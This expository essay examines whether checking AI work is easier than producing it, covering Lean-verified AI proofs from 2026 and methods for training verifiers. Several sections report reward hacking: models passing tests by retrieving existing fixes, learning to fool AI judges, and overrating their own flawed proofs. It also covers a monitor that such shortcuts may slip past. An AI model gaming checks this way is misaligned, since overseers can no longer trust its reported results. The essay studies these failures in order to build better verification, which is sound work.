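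Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a checker need not handle every case. If he can't tell whether a submitted program halts, he can send it back and ask for one whose behaviour is obvious. A commenter observed that most websites similarly don't let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of it is harmless. Instead, they offer a simpler format that gives users less freedom but makes harmful content much harder to write, so checking is manageable.

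Wentworth answered that sending back unclear cases works only if the checker notices that they are unclear. An adversary would look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. In his view, the halting example shows that verification becomes hard when someone else chooses the cases and the checker has to be right about all of them.

Suppose a verifier accepts one in a thousand faulty answers. If a generator's mistakes don't depend on the verifier, the verifier catches 99.9% of them. But if the generator can test 1,000 independent faulty answers against the same verifier and submit one that passes, it will get a faulty answer accepted 63% of the time.

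Any process that keeps the answers a verifier rates highly will also collect the verifier's mistakes, even without hostile intent. In the tournaments that Song and colleagues ran, each round generally added less accuracy than the one before. They attribute this to a growing share of answers that survived because of the verifier's errors. Training a model to score well with a verifier applies the same kind of selection far more strongly.

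Christiano's other main reply was that the claim is about relative difficulty, so checking can be hard and still be easier than doing. Wentworth had argued that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant death. Christiano responded that nobody would be competent to write one under those conditions either. Delegation also doesn't always require a perfect check, since a reasonable chance of getting caught may be enough to deter fraud.

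Christiano applied the same reasoning to computer security. It is extremely hard to confirm that a program has no vulnerabilities, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. But when someone reports a vulnerability, others can usually confirm it. People could therefore use one AI system to find faults in another's work and judge only the faults it reports. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for deceptive computer code, and thought that even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

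Another commenter noted a gap in this plan. The person relying on the program wants to know whether any faults remain, and fixing every reported fault doesn't establish that none do. Similarly, in complexity theory, one set of values is enough to prove that a formula can be true, but no one knows a comparably short proof, for formulas in general, that no values will work. If the fault-finder reports no faults, that is reassuring only if there is reason to think it would have found and reported a serious one.

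The two also disagreed about how much weight to give the lack of known counterexamples. Wentworth argued that people would mostly miss faults that remain unconvincing after someone points them out, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano proposed ways to look for them. Researchers could collect faults that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and compare that time with the effort of producing the work. In software, someone who can't explain a vulnerability convincingly can still prove it by carrying out the attack.

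Christiano's position is stronger when a checker can reject anything unclear and an occasional missed fault is tolerable. Neither condition holds when the work must be free of some hidden fault and a single miss would be disastrous, so Wentworth's objection stands in those cases.

### Five kinds of check

The argument about security shows that a piece of work can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another, so it is more useful to sort tasks by the kind of check they need than by subject.

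| Kind of check | Who or what checks | What the check can miss | Does it improve as models do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical proof checking | A proof assistant, such as Lean | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | The checker stays the same; models may get better at writing formal statements |
| Running tests | A program | Behaviour that no test covers | Only if someone writes better tests |
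| Expert reading | A specialist or an AI model | Errors that look correct, and facts missing from the text | AI readers do; human readers may with AI help |
| Waiting for results | Events, and people who interpret them | Rare or late harm, and the cause of a failure | Analysis may improve, but much of the wait remains |
| Judging an open-ended request | The person who made it, or a model trained on such judgements | Faults that the judge doesn't know to look for | Unclear, because there is no agreed ground truth |

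The experiments on error detection in mathematics are directly relevant to checking by reading. For the other kinds of check, the table is based mainly on arguments and individual examples.

**Mechanical proof checking.** A proof assistant applies fixed rules to every step, so a more capable model is no more likely to get a wrong proof accepted by making it sound persuasive. But someone or something must first find a proof to check. Scott Aaronson explains in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that no algorithm can determine in general which mathematical statements have a proof, so one may still exist even after a long search finds nothing.

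The remaining risk lies in the specification, the statement of what is wanted. Under a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers part of an app. Formal tools can in principle prove that the code does what the client wants, but he argues that in practice, stating those wishes in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the tool's assumptions. In pure mathematics the specification is often short, but the AI-written proofs of 2026 showed that people can still struggle to check a proof that is not in formal language.

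Tests are quick to run because someone has already done the slow work of preparing them. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes this as research done in advance: an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases saves a reviewer from reading the code. The total effort of checking may still be large, but it is worthwhile when many solutions go through the same tests.

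A test checks particular inputs, but a requirement such as "no security holes" applies to every input. Wei gives a website as an example of something any layperson can check. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether a stranger could read the private messages. Tests also stay fixed while the generator improves, and a model trained against them may learn to pass without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) summarises a June 2026 paper from the team behind the Qwen models, which concludes that no fixed scoring function stays effective as the model in training becomes more capable.

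Expert reading can catch problems that nobody thought to write a test for, but it is slow. The mathematicians who graded olympiad solutions for the *Hard2Verify* benchmark spent an average of more than 16 minutes on each step. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Reading also can't reveal every error. Wentworth imagines reading a medical paper about how a certain protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. He could look for statistical tricks or clumsily invented data, but the paper alone wouldn't contain enough information to show whether the result was true.

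AI readers are improving, but so are the generators whose errors they have to find, so reading need not become more reliable. Human readers improve only with help, such as from a model that points to suspicious passages, and they then rely on the model to find those passages.

**Waiting for real-world results.** The quickest way to check some claims is to try them. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to evaluate. When the result arrives, it may not show whose work was at fault. Wentworth describes a product that works only if all 100 people building it do their part correctly. It fails at launch, and a worker who made one component can't tell whether it caused the failure without a large and expensive investigation. The wait can be short, though, since an attack on a computer system can settle a question about its security in minutes.

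More capable models might design better trials or find early signs of success, but they can't speed up side effects that take ten years to appear. They can also propose ideas much faster than trials can finish, so the share of proposals that anyone has tested could fall.

**Judging an open-ended request.** The person who made the request decides whether the result is satisfactory, but may not know what to look for. Wentworth suspects that most of the ordinary goods in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, have faults that he never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A commenter, also relying only on impressions, said that looking into popular products had instead mostly revealed good design choices that weren't obvious at first.

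Wentworth's refrigerator example also shows why a proof doesn't help with this kind of request. An AI system might give him a valid mathematical proof that one refrigerator is the best for him, but the proof would have to assume things about his long-term values, and he says he doesn't understand those well enough to check the assumptions. Research on aligning AI systems may pose the same problem if the people who commission it can't say what a good result would look like.

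Matters of taste belong in the same category. Davidson and colleagues note that people recognise great writing they could never produce, and that language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's text to their own. Checking may therefore be easier than writing. But without an objective measure of quality, researchers can't calculate a selection gain, and predicting people's ratings more accurately doesn't show that a model has become better at judging quality.

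### Does ease of checking predict what AI will master?

In his essay, Wei uses the differences between tasks to make a forecast, which he calls verifier's law. He claims that how easily AI can be trained to do a task is proportional to how easily the results can be verified, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed.

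The law is based on the idea that a neural network learns most when it quickly gets a lot of accurate feedback. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, where a program can measure every attempt. He also notes that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to score.

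The benchmark evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wei himself says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks therefore show that AI masters many checkable tasks, but they include few uncheckable ones for comparison. A fair test would need an independent way to measure performance on tasks that are hard to verify, and such a measure would make them easier to verify. The law also exempts tasks that are impossible to solve. If AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender of the law can always reply that no solution exists or that training hasn't gone on long enough.

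A model can become good at a task that is hard to check. Language models learned to write fluent essays largely by predicting human text, without anyone verifying the claims in each essay. A task that is easy to check with an answer key may not be easy for the model to check without one. Anyone with the key can mark a trivia answer at once, but the models Song and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Wei's law is about training with a reliable checker, so it doesn't imply that a model can act as its own checker.

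The most important limit is that a check available during training may not be available when the model is used. *rethinking verifiability*, a blog post, distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a programming task with test cases, from problems that are similar to others with known answers. Competition mathematics is the second kind. Developers can train a model on old problems with an answer key, then give it a new problem that has none. If the skill carries over, ease of checking during training predicts what the model can do but not whether anyone can check its work, so a model could become very good at tasks where its users can't reliably judge the results.

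## What happened when AI produced mathematics that people struggled to check?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI published mathematics that specialists struggled to check by reading. Some but not all of it came with formal proofs that a computer could check, so the episode is the closest thing so far to a test of verification at the limit of human expertise.

The best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had constructed a flow that breaks down in this way. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that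 about 10,000 copies of the model worked at the same time, exchanging messages, and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to produce a version in the proof assistant Lean.

The written proof is 166 pages long. Several mathematicians called it virtually unreadable, but few thought it was wrong, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected, meaning that Lean accepted every step, and that mathematicians therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

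### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem in a formal language and defines every object in it. For Navier–Stokes, that includes defining a smooth flow, a smooth force and finite energy. The proof is also code, and every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or theorems Lean has already checked. If any step fails, the code does not compile.

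If the code compiles, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the author took no shortcuts. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add a new axiom. An author could even add the theorem itself as an axiom and then prove it in one line. These shortcuts are easy to find, because Lean can list everything a proof relies on. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), which concerns a still-open part of the Navier–Stokes problem, uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let an author treat two statements that imply each other as equal, pick a member from any non-empty collection, and treat equivalent objects as the same object.

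Lean cannot, however, check whether the formal statement says what people intended. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this check the crucial part of verification that humans must still do. They have to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, but they can skip the proof, which is usually far longer.

Even a short statement can contain a mistake. In 2022, a Lean user noticed that the formal version of an algebra exercise described the function f in a line that should have described g. Stanislas Polu, who had worked on the project at OpenAI, replied that the slip made the exercise much easier, though the proof was still valid for the statement as written (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2022).

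Research problems leave more room for such mistakes. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a public collection of formal statements and warns that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy its version of the Yang–Mills problem, which is about four-dimensional physics. Until September 2026, that version also contained a contradictory condition that no theory could satisfy, so anyone could have proved that "every such theory" has any property they chose. In January 2026, Lean users looked into an earlier claim to have solved Navier–Stokes, and one of them, Tomas Skrivan, wrote that he thought the formal statement behind it was wrong (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2026).

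A theorem can also assume the hard part instead of proving it. The Lean library for *The Positive Defect Problem* compiles without gaps, but its theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and the Navier–Stokes equations enter only through their assumptions. The paper states this openly, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily overestimate what Lean had confirmed.

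### A paper and a Lean proof that do not match

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result differs from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) first illustrates the problem with school algebra. The researchers gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT instead wrote a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code compiled even though the argument it was meant to represent was wrong.

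This can happen whenever a model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, because Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper. If the paper's argument is wrong, a faithful translation will never compile, so the model can succeed only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof in detail. In one lemma, the Navier–Stokes paper uses m + 4 derivatives of one function to bound m derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. The difference looks harmless because the functions have infinitely many derivatives, so a fifth extra one is always available. The paper's count also seems right. The four extra derivatives make the terms of an infinite sum shrink four powers faster, and another step uses up one power. That leaves three, and in two dimensions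 the sum converges with anything above two.

The other mismatch is more substantial because both the result and the argument differ. The paper bounds a quantity involving pressure using only the size of the difference between two flows. The bound in the Lean version also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space. Its proof uses different inequalities and avoids a theorem that the paper takes from earlier literature. The paper's bound does not follow from the Lean one, so the Lean proof does not verify that step of the written proof.

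The team checked both passages by hand, work they call "delicate and highly time consuming". When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the same passages, it described each mismatch in about three minutes. This resembles the AI fault-finding that Christiano proposed, although here people had already chosen the passages to examine.

The paper also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This result rules out a method that works for every text, but not a careful check of a particular paper.

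Bastounis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, since Lean has confirmed the theorem but not the written argument for it. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a solution. If OpenAI and Hansen are both right, Lean has checked a proof in code that few people can read, and the separate proof in ordinary mathematical language still needs checking.

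### Correct, wanted, understood

A referee who works through a proof usually learns whether it is correct, whether it establishes the result people wanted, and why that result is true. With Lean, people can be confident that a proof is correct without yet knowing the other two things.

Even the correctness of the Navier–Stokes result took some time to settle. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September from anyone outside OpenAI of a clean build of the code, an audit of its axioms, or confirmation that the formal statements matched the Clay Institute's. Gómez-Serrano's remark that the code compiled appeared at about that time, and Hansen's judgement that it reflects a real solution followed in the autumn. Both support OpenAI's claim, but neither is a published audit of the formal statement.

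The official Navier-Stokes problem consists of four statements. Statements A and B say that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them, while C and D say that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. A and B are still open, so mathematicians don't yet know whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Although C and D explicitly allow a smooth force, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an applied force meets the prize's terms, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

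Mathematicians have made the least progress in understanding the proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not show which parts are important and which are routine. Mathematicians do know something about the general approach, because it builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed singularities by adding up infinitely many well-behaved flows. They had no way to keep the outside force smooth, and few people can yet explain how the new proof does it.

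On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Thousands of others later signed it. One of its complaints, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), was that OpenAI's haste had left no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. Formal checking doesn't help with either, because it only tests whether a proof is valid. Scientific American reported that experts who read an earlier batch of results from GPT-6 Astra concluded that two of the most exciting used existing ideas without proper citation.

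### 722 manuscripts, mostly without formal proofs

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%. These figures don't quite match, perhaps because they count different things, but either way a large share of the results were supported only by written arguments. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted on the *OpenAI Math* page (2026) of Lance Fortnow's site, that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

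OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on. Presumably no Lean proof of the same results existed, since one would have established them despite the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says its internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

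These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure covers only problems found within a day, so it is not an error rate. Infobae's report of 29 November still counts three withdrawals and says OpenAI corrected other papers whose conclusions had been invalid. The low number could mean that most of the work is sound or that few people have read it closely.

Reading the manuscripts has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 related to his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one verified in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs not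 verified in Lean.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures matter for judging the successes, because even a good filter lets through many faulty proofs if it checks enough of them. Suppose no Lean proofs were available, the model had produced one proof for each of the 4,000 problems, and 300 were right. A filter that accepted all the right proofs and only 2% of the other 3,700 would pass 374, of which 74, or about one in five, would be wrong. The real proportions are unknown, and the results with Lean proofs do not have this problem.

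Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have let mathematicians spend their time on what the results mean instead of looking for sign errors in hundreds of papers.

### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October, OpenAI announced more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain problems take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the researchers who proposed the hypothesis agreed to help examine the proof. If the proof holds up, the theoretical gap between solving a problem and checking its solution would be smaller than most theorists assumed, though it could still be large.

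The other major claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium Prize problem, mathematicians must show that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have shown only that the theory exists. Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician who blogs about physics, quotes the company's announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. According to the announcement, the written proof was finished on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October, more than five weeks later. The formal version of Navier–Stokes took 17 hours. OpenAI may have devoted different amounts of computing power to the two, but 17 hours is clearly not the typical time needed to make AI mathematics checkable.

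OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and let them decide when to release it. They said they first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. The independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publishing results called for its immediate release. On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied. Its members had checked that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem and published about a million lines of code, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They relied on Lean to check the proof itself, and said of the written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

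Woit disputes that this was the right result. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he says OpenAI's proof is a compactness argument. He points out that the official problem excludes compactness, or "weak existence", unless the solver also establishes important properties of the resulting theory. A compactness argument starts with approximations, such as versions of the theory on finer and finer grids, and shows that some of them approach a limit. This may establish very little about the limit, which could in principle be a theory whose particles never interact.

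He is a fierce critic of OpenAI, and people close to the problem take a more favourable view. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official problem description with Edward Witten, was on the committee that judged the existence part solved. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept the proof but disagree about whether its conclusion is what the problem requires. Physicists and mathematicians have to agree on what it means for the theory to exist before they can decide that.

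About a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee released the written proof. By then, other groups had used AI agents to produce readable versions from the published Lean code. These versions also need checking, since translation can introduce errors whether it is into or out of Lean. The released manuscript also covers two theories that include matter particles, one of which OpenAI had presented as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's assessments of these parts "highly incomplete". He also notes that the proposed completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to explain why particles have mass.

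### Work that no proof assistant can check

Most results in theoretical physics, a field close to mathematics, have nothing comparable to a Lean proof. Douglas (2026) explains in *Axioms for physical reasoning* that physicists trust most of these results because of non-rigorous arguments. For many, a rigorous proof is out of reach. He proposes writing down the physicists' assumptions as axioms so that Lean can check what follows from them. Lean could then catch errors in the reasoning, but it couldn't check whether the assumptions hold in nature.

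Woit argues that if an unreadable AI paper in mathematics includes a Lean proof of something new and important, readers know it contains something worth the effort to find. They have no such assurance with an unreadable paper in theoretical physics, and language models are good at producing text that only looks valuable.

The October manuscripts without Lean proofs are therefore a better guide to other fields than Navier–Stokes or the existence result for Yang–Mills. Their readers had to rely on their own judgement, and there were far more papers than specialists could work through. Even so, these readers had an advantage over reviewers in most fields, because a written proof contains everything needed to find its mistakes. A patient enough reader could have caught the sign error from the page alone. The medical paper that Wentworth imagined would not contain enough information for a reader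 to find its mistakes.

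## Can better verifiers keep pace with better generators?

Zhou and colleagues found that a given verifier catches fewer errors as generators get stronger. But they kept their verifiers fixed, and developers can train verifiers too, so this trend may not continue as verifiers improve. Part of the measured gap therefore reflects where developers have put their effort. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that developers usually reward a mathematics model for reaching the correct final answer. This doesn't teach the model to judge a proof, and models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

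*Proof-Carrying Cognition* compares a fixed verifier with an updated one in a small programming experiment. The researchers trained a generator against a learned verifier using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. With the verifier fixed, its scores kept rising while the programs' true performance, measured by running them, fell by 90%. When the researchers kept refitting the verifier on true results for a 10% sample, true performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed verifier. Refitting it on an AI judge's verdicts with the same budget worked less well. The paper presents the experiment as a demonstration of a mechanism, not as evidence about leading models.

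Adding a verifier can also keep a training method from stalling. In self-play, one model sets problems and another tries to solve them. The setter gets more reward when the solver fails, so it can score well by writing problems that make no sense. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) had the setter supply an answer with each problem and rewarded it only if a verifier accepted the pair. For integrals, a program can check the answer by differentiating it. Over three rounds, the solver's accuracy on competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 45.4%, 49.7% and then 51.0%, with a smaller gain each round. A rival method without the verifier never got above 31.9%.

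### Training a verifier for written proofs

A program can run code or differentiate a function, but it can't check a proof in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, therefore started from human judgement. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. They then trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict the expert's score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

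This reward lets a verifier give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reports. The researchers therefore had experts score the critiques too, and used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the proof's score. When the meta-verifier's assessment was added to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. The meta-verifier examines only the flaws that the verifier reports, so it cannot catch flaws that the verifier missed.

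The generator learned from both models. It had to write a proof and then assess it, and its reward was

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment gets full marks if its score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates its critique as sound. The generator can receive 0.24 for a hopeless proof if it rates the proof as hopeless, but it receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof that the generator rates as correct receives 1. The researchers added this part because the generator had tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes.

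As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to mark its proofs. The researchers replaced the experts with repeated checks. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every critique that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no check found a genuine flaw, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but do not give a rate of agreement.

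The procedure trains the verifier on labels produced by its own repeated checks. A flaw that it detects in only one check out of ten is likely to turn up at least once in 64 checks, and training on the resulting label can teach it to detect such flaws on the first attempt. Shao and colleagues hope this will keep verification ahead of generation, but it works only for flaws that the verifier can already detect some of the time.

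### What experts graded and what the verifier graded

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran a large search. The final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best and used the critiques to write eight revisions of each. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every revision also received 64 checks, a full search would take about half a million checks per problem.

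| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points (best human: 90) | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
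| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's verifier |
| Olympiad shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rose with more rounds of self-correction | DeepSeek's verifier |

The results that the verifier graded are weaker evidence. DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy this kind of verifier, while OpenAI and Google had not, so part of the lead over GPT-5 and Gemini may come from that training. The expert grades are stronger evidence because, if the verifier had drifted badly during the rounds without human labels, the generator would probably have learned to write proofs that experts reject.

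Other evidence suggests that training can raise a verifier's scores without improving its mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,000 human-graded proofs. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%, but a stricter prompt had reached 58% without training. On solutions with numerical answers, half of them right and half wrong, training raised the share only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that the model had mostly learned to notice poor style, such as missing justifications.

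Human grades can make this kind of shortcut easy to learn. On a test set from the same collection of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that doesn't check the mathematics. It accepts a proof only if the problem doesn't mention a triangle and the proof contains a row of dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry and some of OpenAI's stronger models separate the parts of a proof with dashes.

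DeepSeek's verifier must have rewarded some real mathematics, because a generator that had learned only good style could not have solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems. Mahdavi and colleagues themselves expect more training on harder proofs to help, which is roughly what DeepSeek did. But the contest results show the generator's performance after a very large search. To show that the verifier had kept pace, Shao and colleagues would have to track how often it caught each new generator's mistakes.

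### The Verification Horizon

Alibaba's Qwen team is less optimistic about coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that the old asymmetry is "reversing" for these systems: producing a sophisticated solution has become easy, and confirming that it does what the user wanted is now harder. Users rarely state everything they want, so any check measures only a stand-in for their intention. Training against the check makes this worse by encouraging reward hacking.

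The paper sets three requirements for a check. It should be scalable, meaning practical to run throughout training; faithful, meaning that it measures what the user wanted and not some narrower substitute; and robust, meaning that it stays accurate on unusual inputs and against a generator trained to satisfy it. According to the paper, most existing checks meet only two of these. Software tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of what the user wanted. AI judges are scalable and more faithful, but a stronger generator can learn to fool them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow.

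In its main experiment, the team rewarded a Qwen model for repairing real software whenever the repaired program passed its tests. Some attempts passed by reward hacking, for example by finding an existing fix instead of working one out. In one set, 4.3% of attempts retrieved a solution this way, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Rewarding every pass therefore encourages the shortcut. The team added a monitor that reviewed the full record of each attempt and lowered the reward for suspicious ones. During training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

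Averaged over three benchmarks, successes obtained by reward hacking fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and clean successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse.

The team trained the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects, then used the same monitor to count both the remaining reward hacking and the clean successes. A shortcut that the monitor can't recognise would therefore count as a clean success. The fall to 0.56% shows that training removed the known kinds of reward hacking, but it doesn't show how many unknown kinds remained or how much they added to the 60.53%.

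Tests are of little use when an agent builds a whole project from a written description, because nobody can anticipate every design. For these tasks, the Qwen team used AI evaluators and compared their choices with the results of each project's original tests. Given up to four versions of a project, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best one 70% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 55%. The evaluator's instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Rewriting them several times raised a Qwen evaluator's accuracy from 58% to 67%, but then adding more detailed rules lowered it to 60%. Some early evaluators repaired the code before grading it.

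The budget for better checking could also be put to other uses. A model trained on 9,139 attempts selected by an evaluator scored 23.5 on a test of building projects, while one trained on the same number of randomly selected attempts scored 21.6. Training on all 19,050 attempts, without an evaluator, raised the score to 24.8 but took more computation.

These experiments show that work on verification is worthwhile, but they don't measure the reversal claimed in the paper. Measuring it would require comparing how well successive models produce code with how well the available verifiers judge it. Much like DeepSeek, the Qwen team concludes that in practice developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the generator.

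### Combining weak verifiers

Developers can also get more out of the verifiers they already have. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who define the gap as missed headroom, built a system called Weaver that combines many unreliable verifiers. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they report that answers from Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% accuracy when Weaver chose among them. That is about as accurate as o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, although neither the generator nor any verifier had more than about 70 billion parameters. They then trained a verifier with 400 million parameters to imitate the combination. The small verifier kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

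Weaver shows that missed headroom can shrink while the generator stays the same, so the size of the gap depends partly on how much work has gone into selection. It doesn't show that the gap would stay small as generators improve. The method also relies on an assumption that matters for every scheme that uses repeated checks.

The verifiers differ widely in quality, so Weaver gives the better ones more weight. In tests with 33 verifiers, weighting raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. Finding good weights normally takes many labelled answers, but Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others. This works if the verifiers' mistakes are independent, because they will then agree more often than chance only if their verdicts depend on whether the answer is correct. Verifiers with a shared blind spot also agree when they are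 wrong, so the method will overrate them.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose each check of a flawed proof has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, and the checks are independent. The probability that a flawed proof passes 64 checks is then 0.7⁶⁴, or about 1 in 8 billion. On these assumptions, even a poor verifier will catch almost every flawed proof if developers run it enough times.

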